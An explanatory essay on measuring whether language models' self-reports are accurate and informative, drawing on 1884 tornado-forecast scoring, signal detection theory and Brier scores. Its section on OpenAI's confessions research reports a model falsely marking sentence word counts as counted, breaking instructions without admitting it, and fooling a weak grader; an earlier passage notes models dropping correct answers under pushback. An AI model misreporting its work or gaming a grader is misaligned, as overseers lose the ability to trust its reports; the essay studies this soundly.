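# Testing whether language models' self-reports are informative and whether they are correct

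## Two questions to ask of a model's report about itself

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model answers questions about itself as fluently as questions about anything else. Its answer might be that it is 90% sure, that it notices nothing unusual in its own processing, or that it would not abandon a correct answer under pressure. These are self-reports, which are statements a model makes about its own knowledge, internal state or behaviour. People would like to rely on them, for instance to decide which answers need checking. But fluency is no reason to trust them, because the training text contains many descriptions people have written of their own minds, and a model can imitate these whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them.

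To test a self-report, a researcher needs a ground truth, which is an independently established fact to score the report against. How the researcher gets one depends on what the report is about.

For a model's confidence in an answer, the ground truth is whether the answer is right. That is usually easy to find out, but automatic marking can get it wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and checked by hand every answer that the automatic marking had counted as wrong. Seven of those answers were right. If a model gives a right answer with high confidence and the marking counts it as wrong, the model appears overconfident.

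Claims about internal states are much harder to check, because nobody can look up what a model is "interested" in. One solution is to impose a state by changing the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and then ask the model whether anything has changed. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding the activation pattern for a known concept, a method called concept injection. The other solution is to estimate the state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes, simple readouts that score a model's activations for a state such as happy versus sad, and compared the scores with the model's own ratings from 0 to 9. When the two disagree, the probe may be wrong, so they had to validate the probes separately.

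A model can also predict its own behaviour, and testers can check the prediction against what the model then does, over enough trials to give a rate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured, for each subject, how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, and asked the model to predict those rates.

### Accuracy and informativeness

A thermometer that always reads ten degrees high is never correct, but it is informative. Anyone who knows about the fault can subtract ten to get the exact temperature, and even someone who doesn't know can tell which of two days was warmer. A stopped clock is uninformative, even though it is correct twice a day, because its hands never move.

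The thermometer lacks accuracy, which is how closely reports match the ground truth when taken at face value. The clock lacks informativeness, which is how much knowing the report should change one's estimate of the truth, whatever the report literally says. Many papers instead use "accuracy" for the share of questions a model gets right, which describes its answers. A model that gets most questions wrong can still report accurately how likely it is to be wrong. Testing whether an instrument is informative requires a series of readings taken while the truth varies.

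Since a report can have either property without the other, there are four combinations, and current models supply examples of all of them.

**Informative and correct.** In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of probabilities, and its answers were right more often when it stated higher ones, though it was mildly underconfident. Its Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, was 0.103. Guessing blindly and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. The two models that Meyer and colleagues tested also did well on both counts. They gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the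 time, and their stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by only three to five percentage points. However, the models made only nine and eight mistakes, so those figures rest on little evidence.

A model's report about itself can be informative and still wrong. The clearest case comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only nine. Still, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, compared with 50%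 for guessing. Borrowing terms from the psychology of metacognition, Khaitan and colleagues call the model "metacognitively biased" but say it had good "metacognitive sensitivity". The evidence for sensitivity is weaker than the evidence for bias, because there were only nine successes and some of them were linked problems solved by the same argument.

Reports can also be wrong because they are reversed. A model that answered "yes" exactly when the truth was "no" would be as useful as a perfect one to a listener who knew to flip its answers. Lee (2026) found a weak version of this in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, after asking six models to match each of three handwritten exam answers to its author's age and gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong (correlations between −0.14 and −0.27). Three short texts are too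 little evidence to justify flipping these models' confidence on other tasks.

Sometimes one sentence combines an informative part with a wrong one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated concept injection on two large open models. Neither model ever claimed an injection in the control trials, where there was none, so a "yes" was evidence of an injection. The concept the models then named often gave very little information about what had been injected. When one of them, Qwen, named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times in four.

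A model's self-report can be correct almost every time and still carry no information about the model's state. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked models whether their computation had just changed, both after runs in which he had altered it and after matched runs in which he had not. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "no change" on essentially every trial, altered or not. In ordinary use nobody tampers with a model's activations, so the base rate (how often the thing reported on is true across all trials) is close to zero, and "no change" would be right practically every time. A tester who asked only in ordinary conversations would therefore record near-perfect accuracy. Trials with a real alteration were needed to show that the model's answer did not depend on whether its computation had changed.

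Some reports are **neither informative nor correct**. In the same experiment, Mistral-7B-Instruct did the opposite and reported a change in 95% of the altered runs that produced a scorable answer and in 90% of the untouched ones. As Ferrara points out, a constant answer carries no information, whether it is yes or no. Stated confidence can fail in the same way. In Lee's matching task, DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88%, but it was right 23% of the time when it saw the texts without any framing. Its confidence hardly varied and had no detectable relation to whether it was right.

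### What recalibration can repair

The practical reason to keep the two properties apart is that one kind of failure has a cheap remedy. Recalibration means replacing each stated value by the frequency found to go with it on separate data. It is the equivalent of subtracting ten degrees. The mathematics study shows what the replacement values might look like:

| Stated chance of solving the problem | Problems | Solved |
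|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

A mathematician with this table would treat a forecast of "eighty-something percent" as a chance of a bit better than one in three, and "fifty-something" as about one in twenty. She would want a larger sample before relying on these corrected values, since three out of eight could easily have been one or five by chance, and she would need new problems to check that they hold. The order of the forecasts is useful even without correction. Khaitan and colleagues note that there were four solutions among the 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or more, and five among the other 70.

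Recalibration cannot make an uninformative report informative. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a small image-reading model, Qwen2-VL, whose average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 across 19 conditions of image quality, including one in which it was right 22% of the time. Replacing its stated confidence with its overall success rate would make the figure correct on average, but just as useless for deciding which images a person should check.

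The model may still have the information. A measure of confidence taken from inside Qwen2-VL separated its right answers from its wrong ones quite well. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap during the training of a larger model, OLMo 3 32B, which had to identify which of nine sentences had been perturbed. Early in training, a simple classifier reading the activations picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of base training, the model's own answers were right 89.6% of the time. So when a model's reports are uninformative, adjusting them won't help, but it may be worth reading the activations instead or training the model to report better.

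### Whether the state causes the report, and whether outsiders could know as much

One can compute a report's accuracy and informativeness without knowing how the model produced it. Much of the literature is also about whether the model "introspects", but there is no consensus on what that word means, as Robert Long notes in *Internal experience machines*, a 2026 overview of the field. The word covers two separate questions. One is whether the report causally depends on the state it describes, and the other is whether it contains anything that an outsider could not know.

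Lindsey's definition is the most detailed. He credits a model with introspective awareness when its description of an internal state meets four criteria.

*Accuracy* requires the description to be right.

*Grounding* requires a self-report to depend causally on what it describes, so that if that were different, the report would change to match. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model calling itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture.

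*Internality* requires that the causal influence on a model's report stay inside the model. A model that has been writing obsessively about one subject may reread its own sentences and conclude that it has an obsession. This inference is sensible, but it fails the criterion because it relies on text the model has already written.

*Metacognitive representation* requires the model to have registered the state as its own before putting it into words. If someone asked a model what it was thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love", the model might begin with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation would supply the last word. The sentence would be true and its cause internal, but the model would have recognised nothing until the sentence was finished. Lindsey concedes that he has only indirect evidence on this criterion.

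Grounding addresses the question about cause, and internality and metacognitive representation restrict which causes count. Informativeness is not one of the criteria, but the experiments address it by comparing trials with an injected concept against control trials without one. The thermometer that reads ten degrees high would fail the first criterion, even though it is useful.

A self-report can be informative without being grounded, and the reverse also happens. Developers generally teach models to describe their own architecture correctly, so someone unfamiliar with a model can learn from its report that it is a transformer, even though the information comes from the developers. Martorell and Bianchi showed that pushing a model's activations along the happy–sad direction, or the directions for three other states, usually moved its rating of that state the expected way, by one to two points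 on average, so the rating depends at least partly on the state. Over ordinary ten-turn conversations, however, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for the same states fell. A causal link can be too weak, or too mixed up with other influences, for a listener to learn much from the report.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding, "lightweight" definition. It has two conditions: what the model reports about its own inner state or workings must be correct, and that state or those workings must have helped to cause the report. In their first case, a Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then said that its creative process had included reading the poem aloud several times. The model cannot read aloud, and imitation of human writers explains the description better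 than a causal link to the network's internal processes. The second case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. With the temperature set low, a Gemini model estimated from its own consistent, unadventurous prose that its temperature was "relatively low". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting shaped the prose and the prose shaped the estimate, but it does not meet Lindsey's internality criterion.

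In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer, and he correctly reports that he has a fever. His state caused the reading and the reading caused his report, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that the model must get at its internal state by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which the hungry person feels and everyone else has to infer from outward signs. Models' estimates of their own sampling temperature failed the test for privileged access, since other models given the same text guessed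 just as accurately.

The demand is about usefulness as much as the meaning of a word. If an outside evaluator can do as well from the same text, asking the model adds nothing. A report can therefore be accurate and informative but still redundant. Blandfort and Pawar found, for example, that models' predictions of their own behaviour were no better than their predictions for "capable AI agents in general".

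Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access is not enough for introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some internal state passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable, and its output would have an internal cause, but it wouldn't monitor anything as a state of its own. This seems right as an argument about what counts as introspection, but the rule would still be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the activations were altered.

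Grounding matters to that person for a different reason. It affects whether the reports will keep working. Suppose a model is more confident when a problem's wording is familiar, and the easy problems happen to have familiar wording. Its reports will be informative, and a recalibration table will make them accurate too. But if someone rewrites the hard problems in familiar language, the model will become more confident on them without being more likely to solve them, and the table will no longer correct its reports.

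## Scoring yes-or-no reports, from the tornado forecasts of 1884

The simplest self-report to score is a yes or a no, such as a model's answer when asked whether its computation has just changed. There are four possible outcomes, because the change either happened or didn't, and the model either reports one or doesn't. In the 1880s, during an argument about tornado forecasts, meteorologists worked out several ways to turn counts of these outcomes into a score, and researchers still use most of them.

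### Finley's forecasts

John Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which collected the country's weather reports. From March to May 1884, he studied the weather map twice a day and forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains would be favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He counted "favourable" as right if observers reported a funnel cloud in the district during that time, and "unfavourable" as right if they didn't. In July he published results showing that nearly all his forecasts had been right.

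Finley listed his figures by month and never printed a table of the four outcomes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, made one by adding the months together:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time, but 2,680 of those correct forecasts were that there would be no tornado. In August someone signing as "G" complained in a letter to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right 95% of the time. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert gave the exact figure in September. Someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. (*Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024)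 suggests that G may have been Gilbert, though there is no proof.) The model in Ferrara's experiment that answered "no change" on essentially every trial would do just as well in ordinary use, because there is usually no change to report.

Finley's ground truth was also unreliable. He warned that his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of the false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody saw. In *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Stephenson (2000) thinks unseen tornadoes are the most likely reason Finley forecast almost twice as many tornadoes as observers reported.

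### The replies of Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle

Gilbert fixed this by leaving out the 2,680 correct rejections. That left 123 occasions with a tornado, a forecast of one, or both. Finley was right on 28 of them, a score of 0.23. Meteorologists now call this measure the threat score.

Gilbert saw two problems with the score. A forecaster of equal ability would score higher on a more common event, and some hits are luck. Tornadoes came on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so if Finley had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 would have been hits. Gilbert subtracted this number from both the 28 and the 123, which lowered the score slightly, to 0.216. "Gilbert skill score" usually means this corrected version, but Stephenson uses the name for the uncorrected one.

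The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied in November with a thought experiment in which an infallible witness answers a fraction *i* of the questions and an ignorant witness answers the rest, saying "yes" to a fraction *j* of them regardless of the truth. When there is a tornado, the probability of a "yes" is *i* + (1 − *i*)*j*, which is the hit rate. When there isn't, only the ignorant witness says "yes", so the probability is (1 − *i*)*j*, which is the false-alarm rate. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is therefore *i*, the infallible witness's share of the questions. This difference is called the Peirce skill score.

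Finley's hit rate was 28/51, or 0.549, and his false-alarm rate was 72/2,752, or 0.026. The difference, 0.523, is Peirce's score. The counts can be read as if the infallible witness had answered 52% of the questions and the ignorant one had answered the rest, saying "tornado" about 5% of the time. Finley was never actually infallible, and 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were wrong. Murphy found that later meteorologists reinvented Peirce's score at least twice, once as the "true skill statistic". Beh points out that it is identical to Youden's J, a measure of how well a medical test detects a disease.

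The mathematician Myrick Doolittle wanted to measure the connection between forecasts and tornadoes in both directions, so he multiplied Peirce's difference by a second one. This was the share of "tornado" forecasts that were followed by a tornado (28%) minus the share of "no tornado" forecasts that were (0.9%). Finley's forecasts score 0.142, the square of what statisticians would later call the correlation coefficient.

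In the same paper, Doolittle tried correcting Finley's own measure, the proportion correct, for luck. A forecaster who placed 100 "tornado" forecasts at random among the 2,803 forecasts would be right 2,655.6 times on average, nearly always about the absence of a tornado. Finley was right 2,708 times, or 52.4 more than the random forecaster. A perfect forecaster would have been right 147.4 more times than the random one. Dividing 52.4 by 147.4 gives a score of 0.355. Doolittle thought little of this score, and wrote that removing chance from such mixed percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Paul Heidke proposed it again in 1926 for forecasts of strong winds, and meteorologists now call it the Heidke skill score. Psychologists call the same formula Cohen's kappa.

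The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number was enough to score forecasts. He preferred to show what had followed each kind of forecast. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, compared with 1.8% overall. Köppen's comparison shows informativeness most directly, because it shows how far each forecast should move a listener's estimate. The percentages also depend on how common tornadoes are, so a listener in another season or region couldn't simply reuse them.

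### Agreement and association

All the common scores come from the same four counts:

| Score | Calculation | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | (28 + 2,680) / 2,803 | 0.97 |
| Hit rate | 28 / 51 | 0.55 |
| False-alarm rate | 72 / 2,752 | 0.03 |
| Share of yes answers that are right | 28 / 100 | 0.28 |
| Threat score | 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) | 0.23 |
| Heidke score | (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) | 0.36 |
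| Peirce skill score | 28/51 − 72/2,752 | 0.52 |
| Odds ratio | (28 × 2,680) / (72 × 23) | 45 |

When a tornado was coming, Finley forecast one 28 times and failed to 23 times, so the odds of a "tornado" forecast were 28 to 23, or 1.22. When none was coming, they were 72 to 2,680, or 0.027. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is 45. People often misread this ratio. *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives 45 to 1 as the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. Those odds were 28 to 72, so a false alarm was much more likely than a hit.

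Some of these scores measure agreement with the truth, which corresponds to accuracy, and others measure association with it, which corresponds to informativeness. To help tell them apart, the next table scores three forecasters whose informativeness is known in advance: one who always says "no", one who always says "yes", and one who always says the opposite of Finley. The last column shows what Finley would score with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate if tornadoes had come on half of all occasions.

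| Score | Always "no" | Always "yes" | Opposite of Finley | Finley, 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Hit rate | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| False-alarm rate | 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Share of yes answers that are right | undefined | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Threat score | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Heidke score | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.52 |
| Peirce skill score | 0 | 0 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
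| Odds ratio | undefined | undefined | 0.02 | 45 |

The proportion correct measures only how often forecasts match outcomes. A forecaster who always says "no" scores higher on it than Finley, and Finley's score falls from 0.97 to 0.76 when tornadoes become common, although he is no worse at recognising them. The share of yes answers that are right and the threat score also measure agreement, but they leave out cases where a tornado was neither forecast nor seen. Both rise steeply with the base rate.

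The hit rate is the share of occasions with a tornado on which the forecast predicted one, and the false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without a tornado on which the forecast predicted one. Neither rate means much alone. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a hit rate of 95% in Ferrara's experiment but also a false-alarm rate of 90%, so its Peirce score is only 0.05.

The Heidke score is harder to classify because it gives zero for constant answers, as a measure of association does, but it measures agreement beyond chance. Reversing Finley's forecasts leaves them exactly as informative, yet the Heidke score drops from 0.36 to −0.02, which most readers would take to mean that the forecasts were worthless. The Peirce score becomes −0.52 and the odds ratio becomes 1/45, each as far from its no-information value (zero for the Peirce score, one for the odds ratio) as before, but on the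 other side. Doolittle's score stays at 0.142 because squaring removes the sign. It therefore measures association alone, but anyone using it has to find out separately whether the answers should be reversed.

The Peirce score and the odds ratio also stay the same when the base rate changes, as long as the hit rate and false-alarm rate do. This helps in testing language models, because an experimenter may alter the model's computation in half the trials, though such alterations are very rare in ordinary use. But the share of yes answers that are right falls as the event becomes rarer. If a model had Finley's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and the event it reported occurred in one of every 10,000 conversations, only about one in 480 of its yes answers would be right.

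However, the hit rate and false-alarm rate may not stay the same. A tester can lower the false-alarm rate by adding cases in which the answer is obviously "no". If Finley had also issued 2,752 correct "no tornado" forecasts for calm winter nights, his Peirce score would have risen slightly to 0.54 and his odds ratio would have doubled to 92. Henry Hazen, another contributor to the dispute, thought it important in 1887 to distinguish a tornado's probability on any day of the year from its probability on the 50 or so days when tornadoes were very likely. Similarly, the control trials for a model's self-reports should resemble the real ones in everything except the thing the model is supposed to notice.

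A good score should also give a forecaster no reason to distort his forecasts. Stephenson imagines Finley tossing a coin each time he was about to forecast a tornado, and forecasting one only if it came up heads. That would leave him with about 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses. Discarding half his warnings this way would have raised his proportion correct from 96.6% to 97.4%. His Peirce score would have halved to 0.26, and his odds ratio would have fallen proportionally less, to 28.

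These figures are estimates from a limited number of cases. Stephenson puts the standard error of Finley's Peirce score at 0.07, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.39 to 0.66. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the hit rate, because there were only 51 tornadoes. The range is probably too narrow, since it treats every forecast as independent, and one storm system can bring tornadoes to several neighbouring districts on the same afternoon. Unlike Finley, experimenters who control when the reported state is present can make it present on half the trials. This gives them a good estimate of both rates, from which they can work out how likely a "yes" is to be correct at the base rate found in practice.

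### Sensitivity and readiness to say yes

A forecaster who can tell tornado weather from quiet weather still has to decide how strong the signs must be before he says "tornado". The Peirce score depends on both his ability and this decision. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two with a simple model.

Suppose that a forecaster has some evidence for a tornado on each occasion, and says "tornado" whenever it exceeds a threshold. The strength of the evidence follows one bell curve on occasions with a tornado and another, equally wide but centred on a lower value, on occasions without one. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d-prime. It measures sensitivity, or how well the forecaster's evidence distinguishes the two kinds of occasion. The lower his threshold, the readier he is to say yes.

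To calculate d-prime, one converts each rate into a *z* value, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it, and subtracts:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Finley's sensitivity is *z*(0.549) − *z*(0.026) = 0.12 − (−1.94) = 2.06. The next table shows what would happen if he kept that sensitivity and moved only his threshold.

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Proportion correct | Peirce score | Odds ratio |
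|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (false-alarm rate of 0.1%) | 8 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 180 |
| Finley's own | 28 | 72 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 45 |
| Halfway between the two centres | 43 | 416 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 32 |

So a low Peirce score has two possible explanations. The model may be unable to tell whether anything has happened to it, or it may be able to tell but rarely say so. The difference matters for improving the reports, because rewording the question might fix the second problem. Reversing the answers makes d-prime negative, as with Finley's opposite, whose d-prime is −2.06. Changing the base rate doesn't affect d-prime unless it also changes the hit rate or the false-alarm rate.

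The weakness of d-prime is that it relies on the two bell curves, and a single table of yes-or-no answers cannot show whether they are realistic. Stephenson points to evidence that in real forecasting data the odds ratio stays nearly constant as the threshold moves. If that were true of Finley, the last column of the table would read 45 all the way down, and d-prime would be what varied. To find out, a tester needs answers at several thresholds, which graded reports provide. (AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, summarises all the thresholds at once.)

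Rates of exactly zero or one are also a problem for d-prime, because their *z* values are infinite. If a model always says "no" or always says "yes", d-prime is undefined. The two models that Lederman and Mahowald tested never claimed an injection in the control trials, so both d-prime and the odds ratio would be infinite even if the models had noticed only one injection in a hundred. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small amount to each count, but the result then depends heavily on how many trials they ran. The Peirce score doesn't have this problem, and it equals the hit rate when there are no false alarms.

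### What the answers are worth to someone who has to act

Whether 0.52 is a good score depends on what someone would do with the forecasts. Peirce ended his note with a formula for the average profit per forecast, and Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the modern version. Before each occasion, someone can pay a cost *C* for protection. If they don't pay and the event happens, they lose *L*.

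Take a business that can protect itself for $1,000 and would otherwise lose $55,000 whenever a tornado came. Over Finley's 2,803 occasions, its total expense would be:

| Policy | Protection | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | $0 | $2,805,000 | $2,805,000 |
| Always protect | $2,803,000 | $0 | $2,803,000 |
| Protect when Finley says "tornado" | $100,000 | $1,265,000 | $1,365,000 |
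| Protect only when a tornado is coming | $51,000 | $0 | $51,000 |

Without forecasts, the least the business can spend is $2,803,000. Finley's forecasts would save $1,438,000 of that, and perfect forecasts would save $2,752,000. So his forecasts provide 52% of the possible saving, which is his Peirce score.

This works because the ratio of cost *C* to loss *L* in the example, 1 to 55, is also the base rate of tornadoes. Call the base rate *p*, the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*. Compared with never protecting, each hit saves *L* − *C* and each false alarm wastes *C*, so the average saving is *pH*(*L* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*FC*. When *C* = *pL*, this simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)*L*(*H* − *F*). Perfect forecasts have *H* − *F* = 1, so the forecasts' saving divided by that of perfect forecasts is *H* − *F*. Richardson shows that this is also the greatest relative value the forecasts can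 have for any user. At that cost-to-loss ratio, always protecting and never protecting cost the same on average, so the user gains the most from knowing which occasions are dangerous.

Every other business gets a smaller share of the possible saving from Finley's forecasts. If protection cost a tenth of the loss, for example, the share would be 39%. The forecasts are useful only when the cost falls between two limits, which are Köppen's percentages. If protection cost more than 28% of the loss, the business would do better never to protect, because only 28% of Finley's tornado warnings came true. If it cost less than 0.9% of the loss, the business would do better always to protect, because tornadoes followed 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts.

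The same arithmetic applies to a company that uses a model's self-reports to decide which of the model's answers a person should check. *C* is the cost of a check, and *L* is the damage from a bad answer that nobody catches. The Peirce score alone gives the most that the reports could be worth to any user, but they may be worth nothing to this company.

### OpenAI's 4.4%

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes reports of this kind. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer when asked. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and states whether it followed them. During training, a separate model graded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure could not lower the reward for the answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and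 18 words. The model wrote the required number in brackets after each sentence, as if it had counted, but the first sentence, marked 12, has 11 words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

Each run falls into one of Finley's four cells. If the model breaks an instruction, admitting it is a hit and not admitting it is a miss. If the model obeys, confessing anyway is a false alarm and not confessing is a correct rejection. OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour and reported that the probability of "false negatives", averaged over those tests, was 4.4%.

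OpenAI defines its 4.4% figure as the probability that the model breaks an instruction *and* then doesn't confess, so it is a share of all runs, including those with nothing to confess. A reader could easily take it to mean that the model concealed 4.4% of its breaches, because a false-negative rate in medicine and statistics is usually the number of misses divided by the number of cases in which the thing was present. Finley missed 23 of 51 tornadoes, so his rate was 45% by the usual definition, but it would be 0.8% (23 of 2,803) by OpenAI's.

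How many breaches the model failed to admit therefore depends on how many it committed:

| Runs in which the model broke an instruction | Share of those breaches it did not admit |
|---|---|
| 4.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 5.5% |

The announcement's text gives no overall rate of broken instructions, although a chart divides the outcomes on each test set into the four cells. Since OpenAI chose tasks that would provoke breaches, the lower rows are more plausible than the upper ones. OpenAI writes that the model was "very likely to confess" when it misbehaved. In a separate experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool, and by the end the model confessed to nearly 100% of its breaches. That figure is a true hit rate, but it comes from a different training run.

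Even a known hit rate would not show that the confessions were informative. A model that confessed after every answer would have no false negatives, but its confessions would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Reports can be "very likely to be accurate", as OpenAI says confessions are, and still miss nearly half of what they are meant to catch, as Finley's forecasts did. The false-alarm rate, the share of obedient runs after which the model confessed anyway, is still missing. Suppose it was 5%. If the model broke instructions in half of all runs, the Peirce score would be 0.91 − 0.05 = 0.86, and about 95% of its confessions would be true. If it broke them in a tenth of all runs, the score would be 0.56 − 0.05 = 0.51, about the same as Finley's, and only 55% of its confessions would be true.

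## Scoring stated probabilities with the Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

Many self-reports are probabilities, such as a model's statement that it is 95% sure of an answer. One wrong answer doesn't show that 95% was the wrong figure, since a well-calibrated model will still be wrong about one time in twenty when it says 95%. Testers therefore give each stated probability a penalty that depends on whether the answer was correct, and average the penalties over many questions.

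The most common penalty comes from Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A stated probability of 95% gets a penalty of 0.0025 if the model's answer is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The average penalty is the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for the worst possible ones. Brier's original version added the squared differences for both outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large.

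### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier worried that forecasters would choose forecasts for their effect on the score. Some reasonable-looking scores encourage this. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100%, it is 0.30, so exaggerating lowers her expected penalty. If the difference is squared, her expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.30 for 100% and 0.25 for 50%.

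This works for any probability. If the event has probability *q* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected squared penalty is

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*f* − *q*)² is zero only when *f* equals *q*. A score is "strictly proper" if forecasters get the best score on average only by stating the true probability. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) analyses this class of scores in general.

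A strictly proper score gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if the forecaster is trying to score well. If nobody trained a model on the Brier score, a bad score doesn't show that the model is misreporting information it has.

The Brier score also has a monetary meaning for users like the business described earlier, which could pay a cost *C* for protection or risk a loss *L*. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, note that the score measures the value of forecasts to a group of users whose ratios of *C* to *L* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each user buys protection whenever the stated probability exceeds their own ratio, their average expense exceeds what it would be with perfect forecasts by half the Brier score times *L*.

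### Murphy's identity

A single Brier score mixes accuracy with informativeness. Murphy showed how to separate them in 1973. A short derivation of his result needs only the algebra above.

Put all the questions on which the model stated the same probability *f* into one group, and let *o* be the share of them that it got right. In that group, a share *o* of the penalties are (1 − *f*)² and the rest are *f*². Their average is *o*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *o*)*f*², which is the expression from before with *o* in place of *q*. So the group's average penalty is (*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*), and over all the questions

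Brier score = mean of (*f* − *o*)² + mean of *o*(1 − *o*)

Now let *b* be the share of all the questions that the model got right. The mean of *o* over all questions is *b*, so the mean of *o*(1 − *o*) is *b* minus the mean of *o*². The mean of (*o* − *b*)² is the mean of *o*² minus *b*². Adding these two quantities gives *b* − *b*², or *b*(1 − *b*). The mean of *o*(1 − *o*) is therefore *b*(1 − *b*) minus the mean of (*o* − *b*)², and

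Brier score = mean of (*f* − *o*)² − mean of (*o* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The first term is the calibration error, the gap between the probabilities the model stated and how often it was right. Murphy called it reliability, although a higher value is worse. The second term, resolution, measures how much the model's accuracy differs between groups. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate, which is the share of questions the model gets right. It is 0.25 when the base rate is 50% and 0.09 when it is 90%, so raw Brier scores from tests with different base rates aren't comparable.

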